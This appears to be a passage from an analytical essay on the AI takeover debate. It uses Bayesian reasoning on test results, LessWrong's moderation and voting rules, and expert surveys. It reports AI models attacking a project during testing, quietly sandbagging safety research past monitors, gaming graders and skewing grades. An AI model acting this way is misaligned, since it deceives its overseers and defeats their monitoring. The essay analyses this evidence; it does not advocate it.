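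How far these results should change anyone's mind depends on what each side expected beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares weren't worried about existing systems, but they predicted that training an AI to be nice wouldn't make it reliably nice in new situations. Collier thought current methods worked fairly well on current systems, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was hardly ever openly hostile. Someone with that view could still expect a few bad results when testers remove the safeguards and go looking for them. So the attack on the software project only slightly supports the pessimists' view.

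The OpenAI result is a better test, because the two sides had disagreed about something close to it. Kraus had hoped that AI systems would soon be both able to help with alignment research and safe enough to trust, and that cheap models could monitor more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that an AI able to do the research wouldn't be trustworthy. The result went the way Yudkowsky and Soares expected, though one case doesn't show that monitoring can't be improved.

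Here are some invented numbers for how probable each result was if training often fails to give AI systems the intended goals, and if it mostly succeeds:

| Result | Training often fails | Training mostly works | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model attacks a real project in a test | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| A model quietly does worse on safety research and monitors miss it | 45% | 15% | 3 |
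| Newer models attack less but mention being tested more often | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |

The first two results may share a cause, such as training that rewards finishing a task by any means, so it is safer to count them as one surprise with a ratio of 3. The combined ratio is then 2.5, compared with 5 if all three are multiplied separately. An optimist who gave training a 10 percent chance of often failing should move to about 22 percent, and a pessimist who gave it 95 percent should move to about 98 percent.

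The effect on the conclusion is smaller. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that training often fails, and gives a takeover a 20 percent chance if it does and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. The results raise their credence in a takeover from 11 to about 15 percent. Their credence would not move much further without evidence about whether an AI could win and whether people would react in time.

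### Counting every result for one side

Results like these make it easy to break the rule of conservation of expected evidence. A pessimist can say that the attack shows bad goals and that newer models attack less only because they recognise tests. An optimist can dismiss the attack as an artefact of the test and credit the drop in attacks to better training.

Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of something similar. They now argue that AI systems will have alien values because developers grow them through training and don't understand the result. But in 2006, when Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI by hand, he reached the same conclusion because he thought an AI that rapidly improved itself would change its values along the way. If AI systems would end up with alien values either way, learning that developers grow them shouldn't make anyone more confident in that conclusion.

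Uuk and colleagues come close to the same problem when they write that weak results from current systems don't count against the theory, because the danger may appear only in more capable ones. If so, alarming results from current systems can't support the theory much either.

A single experiment can also help both sides because it bears on different premises. *Book Review*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the writer republished the review, he added an Anthropic experiment that counted against this objection. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the author. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When told instead that positive grades would lead to punishment, they gave them 3 percent of the time.

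The models seem to have skewed their judgements to spare someone from punishment, which supports the claim that AI systems can act on preferences nobody asked them to follow. But reluctance to get someone punished is a familiar human motive, so the result is also evidence against the claim that those preferences will be alien. Pessimists and optimists who cite only the point that favours their view leave out relevant evidence.

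Stating expectations before a test guards against this. Someone who thinks shutdown experiments are too artificial should describe a convincing one, and anyone who thinks a model's good behaviour may be an act should say what would reassure them, such as the model behaving well when it has strong evidence that nobody is watching.

### Positions in late 2026

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worried that AI training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano helped invent the kind of training he was criticising, and his warning rests mainly on the premise that such training doesn't fix an AI's goals.

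Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a very different view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will determine how soon it affects the world. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They want stronger institutions, and call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence. They disagree with Christiano mainly about how quickly AI's abilities turn into power.

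MacAskill is somewhere between them. In his reply to Bensinger, he described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, from 1 to 40 percent, and said he had given 1 to 10 percent on a podcast. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one year. He favours many measures that each help a bit, including slowing down that burst, and doubts that only a worldwide halt could make a difference.

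People who know this debate well still misread each other. MacAskill wrote in his review that the risk of takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger thought this might be a polite way to describe a 1 in 10,000 chance, and that MacAskill was broadly content with how things were going. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, told Bensinger that MIRI's staff often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "Y guarantees that this will be fine". Bensinger agreed that he had been overconfident, but still thought the review would mislead most readers.

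Christiano's "high risk" is as open to misreading as the "very real chance" in Sabien's example, and this matters for judging the warning later. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, someone who gave it a 20 percent chance will have been only mildly wrong, and someone who gave it 80 percent much more so.

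## How the site screens arguments, and how much its agreement shows

People who look up AI takeover on LessWrong find arguments that moderators have let through and members have upvoted. If most of these arguments reach the same conclusion, the case for it may be strong, or critics may have never got onto the site or may have left. Readers need to know how the site decides what people see before they can judge how much the agreement shows.

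### From first post to full member

Moderators reject most of what newcomers write. In 2023 one moderator reported rejecting about nine comments a day, while only two or three from fairly new members met the standard. The same moderator compared submitting a first post to applying to a university, but worried that this warning would deter the wrong people, since anyone careful enough to read it would probably have written an acceptable post.

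According to LessWrong's guide for new users, newcomers should show that they know the existing arguments on a topic, and then build on them or explain why they are wrong. Moderators are particularly strict with newcomers who write about AI, because so many do. People who only want to ask about an idea can use the open threads, where standards are much lower.

Asking people to answer existing arguments saves members from repeating old debates, and the guide says that newcomers may question the site's common positions. But it takes more work for sceptics of the usual case for AI risk, who have years of posts to answer first, than for believers, who can refer to that case in a sentence. Suppose 100 newcomers write about AI, half believers and half sceptics. If moderators judge only the quality of the posts, they might approve 40 percent of the believers' and 20 percent of the sceptics'. Two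 thirds of the new members would then be believers, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Moderators display rejected posts on a public page, without the authors' names, so that anyone can check their decisions. A critic who suspected bias could use the page to compare rejected sceptical posts with accepted posts that express worry. But the page can't show how many sceptics read the guide and never wrote anything.

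After approval, moderators watch a new member's next few contributions, and look again at anyone whose total score falls below zero or who gets several bad scores in a row. New members are limited to three comments a day and one post a week at first, and the limit loosens as they earn karma, the points from other members' votes. The guide also announced automatic limits for people with very low karma. If members vote against what they disagree with, these limits will give people with unpopular views fewer chances to defend them.

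### What the votes measure

Members whose own writing has earned more karma have stronger votes, and anyone can cast an extra-strong vote when they care a lot, so a high score doesn't mean that most readers liked a post or comment. If eight new members each add one point to a comment and one established member takes away ten, the comment ends up at −2.

Members can vote separately on whether they want to see more comments like a given one and whether they agree with it. If a comment has +30 for quality and −20 for agreement, readers valued it even though most of the voting weight was against its conclusion. This is a good way to protect dissent, but the guide describes it only for comments. Posts, where people make their main arguments, have a single score, and voters are supposed to keep the two judgements separate themselves.

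Votes are secret, and moderators look at who cast them only when they suspect abuse. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka says he suspects that about three replies into a discussion, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active members. He says he isn't confident about this, because he doesn't look at the voting data. If he is right, an author who is downvoted there may mistake the views of a small group for those of the whole site.

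One critic thought people who promoted worries about AI did much better on the site than people who dismissed such worries, and wanted only moderators to see karma. Hiding karma would reduce the pressure to conform, but readers would lose a quick way to choose among hundreds of posts.

### Text written by language models

In March 2026 the moderators changed their rules on text written by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Previously, anyone who used one for writing had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, verify every claim and avoid the typical chatbot style. The last condition made the rule a ban in practice. Moderators enforced it fairly consistently against newcomers but very inconsistently against established members.

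Under the new policy, which the moderators explain in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), authors can include machine-written text in their posts if they put it in marked blocks that name the model. The same rule covers human writing that a model has substantially revised and model writing that a person has revised. Light editing is exempt, as are code and any facts or arguments that someone found with a model's help but put in their own words. Software rejects posts with too much apparent machine writing outside the blocks, and it now checks established members as well as new ones. A newcomer's post that consists mostly of such blocks will probably still be rejected.

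The moderators' reason is that a post is testimony. Readers want to know what a person thinks and to be able to ask why. Suppose a forecaster writes that AI will probably automate AI research by 2030, and a model polishing the text changes "probably" to "almost certainly". A reader who asks why the forecaster is so sure is then asking about confidence the forecaster doesn't have. The moderators think that editing by models often changes the meaning like this, and that authors miss it because the smooth style leads them to skim.

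Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that the policy put very different kinds of help under one label. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it in his own style and then edits the result. He thought several of his most popular posts would have needed the label, which readers would take as a sign of "slop". He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. Habryka answered that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even members with high karma kept getting it wrong. But he said that dictation tidied by a model needed no label if the editing was light. The detection software hadn't flagged Nanda's posts.

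Another moderator wanted a stricter approach, with machine-written blocks that looked more like quotations. This moderator thought that authors vouch that a sentence is worth reading when they publish it, and that this matters more than whether the "I" in it is accurate. A later critic thought the rules would mostly burden honest people, since others would ignore them, and would make writing harder for non-native English speakers. Habryka replied that the new policy allowed almost everything the old one did and more.

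Extending the software to established members carries a risk that depends on how many of their posts are machine-written. Suppose the software catches 95 percent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. If 30 percent of newcomers' posts are machine-written, a flagged post from a newcomer has a 95 percent chance of being machine-written. If only 3 percent of established members' posts are machine-written, the chance for a flagged post of theirs is about 60 percent. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a person should look at flagged posts by established members before rejecting them.

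The appeal to testimony is strongest for claims that depend on someone's judgement, as most credences about AI catastrophe do. If a model made up a credence, readers learn nothing from it about what the author has concluded. The appeal is weaker for a calculation, because readers can check the steps no matter who wrote them.

### How hard a critic may press

In August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's most persistent critics, for three years. Achmiz asks authors for definitions and examples, and keeps asking if the answers don't satisfy him. Moderators had first warned him roughly eight years earlier, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka wrote that almost every year since 2018 he had spent about a hundred hours trying to get Achmiz to comment differently.

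Habryka thinks a forum can fail in two ways. People may protect each other's reputations and never criticise, as he thinks they do on LinkedIn, or they may sneer at everything without saying exactly what is wrong. He accepted that Achmiz helped prevent the first failure, but thought Achmiz was pushing the site towards the second.

His main argument was that answering a critical comment well takes longer than writing one, by his guess about five times as long. At that rate, a critic who spends ten minutes on each of 12 questions uses two hours, and the author needs ten to reply. The critic can stop at any time, but readers may take the author's silence as an admission. One determined person can therefore wear out almost any author, however good the posts are. If enough authors give up, the site will have fewer ideas to test.

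Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz, answered in May 2026 with an 18,000-word defence, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. Davis argues that it is normal for checking work to be easier than producing it, that authors who want to know the truth should see a persistent critic as someone checking their work for them, and that readers can vote down questions that aren't worth answering. Davis also thinks a forum can't force people to improve their arguments unless someone is willing to say that an answer isn't good enough.

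Davis also defended treating an unanswered question as evidence. Authors ignore questions for many reasons, but those who have an answer are more likely to give one, so readers would be wrong to conclude nothing from silence.

Bayes' rule implies that an author's silence is some evidence that they can't answer a critic's question, but that it is weaker evidence when they face many questions. Suppose authors who can answer a question do so 60 percent of the time, and authors who can't still post some reply 10 percent of the time. Silence is then 90/40, or 2.25, times as likely from an author who can't answer, which raises a 20 percent chance that the author has no answer to 36 percent. But an author with 50 questions waiting might answer only 5 percent of those they could, and post a reply to 1 percent of those they couldn't. The ratio is then only 99/95, which raises the 20 percent to about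 21 percent.

Habryka and Davis also disagreed about the facts. Habryka wrote that many leading authors had named Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post. He had earlier listed Scott Alexander and the writer Jacob Falkovich among those Achmiz discouraged. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him, though he later deferred to Habryka about a conversation they might have had in 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz had turned into a good one. Several other authors did dislike Achmiz's comments, but Sabien, who wrote *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, was the only person Davis found who had clearly withheld a post because of him.

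Habryka said he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen the harm himself. Davis replied that if Achmiz's comments were driving authors away, one would expect complaints, so their absence would have been evidence against the theory. Davis is right, again because of conservation of expected evidence.

Davis also thought a lighter remedy was enough. Authors with sufficient karma can already ban anyone from commenting on their own posts, and eight had banned Achmiz. Habryka answered that Achmiz publicly criticised authors who used this power, which made authors reluctant to use it. Davis looked through those comments and thought they were all reasonable for a banned critic to make.

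Habryka makes such decisions alone. He considered appointing a panel of judges but thought its members would put in less effort than someone whose job and reputation were at stake. He promised that people could publish their disagreement. But when one member asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment on his own post, because he didn't want the argument to keep restarting. Davis's reply appeared as a separate post.

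Settling the dispute would require comparing the good posts that persistent questioning kept authors from writing with the errors it caught. Neither Habryka nor Davis made that comparison. When authors leave, the site has fewer scenarios to examine. Members' acceptance of the remaining scenarios is also weaker evidence if a stubborn critic has left, because those scenarios have survived less criticism.

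### Ten supporters and one source

Suppose you give a claim a credence of 1 percent, then learn that ten members believe it. Suppose also that each member is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. If they reached their views independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and your credence should rise to 99.8 percent. If all ten believe the claim only because they read the same essay and trusted it, you have one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, and your credence should rise to about 3 percent.

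Most real groups are somewhere in between. If each of the ten also did a little checking of their own, with a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be 3 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 19, and the credence would rise to about 16 percent. Asking members what they checked is therefore more useful than counting them.

Counting members is also misleading because people who reject a community's central beliefs tend to leave it. If everyone who rejected a claim left, the remaining members would agree on it whether or not it was true, so their agreement would not be evidence for it. A better measure would be the share of people who accept the argument among all those who have studied it carefully, including those who left, but nobody keeps a list of these people.

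Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give reasons to expect a lot of overlap. They studied web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruiting and research reinforce each other.

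They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and then takes a job building language models. Other students follow similar paths into universities and policy organisations. When a company researcher, a professor and a government adviser all warn about AI, they may look like independent sources, but they started from the same reading. This doesn't make them wrong. Physicists also learn from the same textbooks, but they can run experiments that would expose a shared mistake, and nobody can run such an experiment for an AI takeover.

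Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) describes a field in which researchers in the San Francisco area and London also often share funders, offices, friends and partners. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since the start of 2024. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder. It quotes researchers who study claims about scheming AI systems and warn that most such claims come from a small, close-knit group of overlapping authors who already expect very powerful AI soon, and who may therefore read too much into odd behaviour. They compare this to the 1970s, when people who hoped to teach language to apes saw more in the animals' signs than was there.

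Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, examined much worse cases in a 2025 essay on rationalist groups that became like cults, including the Zizians, who have been linked to several killings. Brennan found that members of these groups tended to cut themselves off from outsiders, believe that enormous stakes depended on them, and spend long hours analysing each other's psychology. Brennan chose groups that had gone wrong, so the essay can't show how often this happens, and most LessWrong members have never joined anything similar. But when members of a small group talk only to each other, their agreement is close to that of ten people who all rely on one source, though it may feel to them like agreement among ten separate sources.

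### An outside critic and a survey of experts

The best-known test of how LessWrong treats a serious outside critic came in May 2012, when Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, posted his reasons for not recommending donations to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He thought the institute's picture of AI catastrophe required many separate claims to be true, and that it hadn't exposed its reasoning enough to people who could test it. He also thought it had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own plans, and a tool like Google Maps, which shows the driver the best route but doesn't steer the car.

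Members voted Karnofsky's critique up until it was among the highest-scoring posts in the site's history. The institute's director accepted much of his criticism of how the institute was run, while Yudkowsky argued that a powerful planning tool would be neither as simple nor as safe as it sounded. This reception counts against the idea that members vote down whatever threatens their beliefs. But Karnofsky was already well known and advised donors, so it is weak evidence of how an unknown sceptic would fare. He later came to regard AI as a major risk and helped lead Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder. A critic's change of mind is some evidence that the risk is real, but he had spent the intervening years talking to people who believed it was.

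Experts still disagree about whether AI will be a tool or an agent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group expected AI to remain a controllable tool without goals of its own, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Of all the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. Many must therefore have held both views.

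Sceptics tended to know fewer AI safety terms. Of the experts, 21 percent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

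Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in that view. This doesn't establish that learning the terms changes people's views, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn them, and they often do so in the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, along with its conclusions. When Field had the experts read short passages about AI risk, their opinions hardly moved, though a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for studying the subject.

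The sample has problems too. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten responded, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Still, the result suggests that when weighing expert opinion, it is useful to ask whether sceptics have examined and rejected the main arguments or never encountered them, and whether believers have encountered the best objections.

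### Journals, forums and a code of norms

Sending work to academic journals is one way to get more independent checking, which would make agreement more informative. After titotal found the errors in AI 2027's model, the economist Tyler Cowen praised the critique and took it as a reason the team should have submitted its work to a journal. Mowshowitz was baffled by the conclusion. Hundreds of people had seen drafts of AI 2027, whereas a journal would typically have asked two or three reviewers. Circulating it widely had also brought in a critic willing to read the code and publish his findings within about ten weeks.

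A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article thought he had missed the point of journal review. An editor independent of the authors picks reviewers, who can be frank because they are anonymous. The authors have to satisfy them before anyone else sees the work. Most people who read AI 2027 will never read titotal's critique. They may see pages of supporting research and assume someone has checked it. Journal review also doesn't prevent further critiques after publication.

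Academic peer review has its own failings, as Transformer reports. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which is a long time in AI. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many overworked academics have handed the job to ChatGPT that a leading conference condemned the practice. But some of the reasons for avoiding academic publication are less respectable. When the AI researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers with such a narrow audience have good reason to look for other readers.

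The two kinds of review catch different problems. Volunteers commenting on a draft may each assume that someone else has run the code. A journal reviewer is responsible for checking the work but may lack the time or skill to do it well. Before publishing an influential forecast, the team could pay two or three outsiders to try to break the model, then release their reports with the forecast. That would take less time than journal review and would protect readers who never see a later correction.

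Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more formal remedy, a set of eight principles. Among other things, researchers should register their hypotheses in advance, release data and code, report failures, and keep a record of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they should also commission at least one independent team to try to prove the result wrong. The principles are meant to make the evidence easier for other people to check, not to certify any AI system as safe.

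In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample was small, Navaie was the only rater, and the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Still, the pattern resembles a weakness on LessWrong, where writers can quickly add an epistemic status to a post, but nobody has checked whether the stated confidence is justified.

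The proposal would also bias estimates of AI risk upwards. Navaie wants people to treat every claim that a system is safe as if it were false, because a mistaken one could be disastrous. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a system, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. It is a poor rule for estimating how likely a catastrophe is, because warnings would face less scrutiny than reassurances. Navaie even writes that when a model appears to pass a safety test, the pass may be evidence of deception. Counting both a pass and a failure as signs of danger violates conservation of expected evidence. For forecasts, a paper that reports a scheming AI should have to survive a hostile outside check just as much as one that reports a safe AI.
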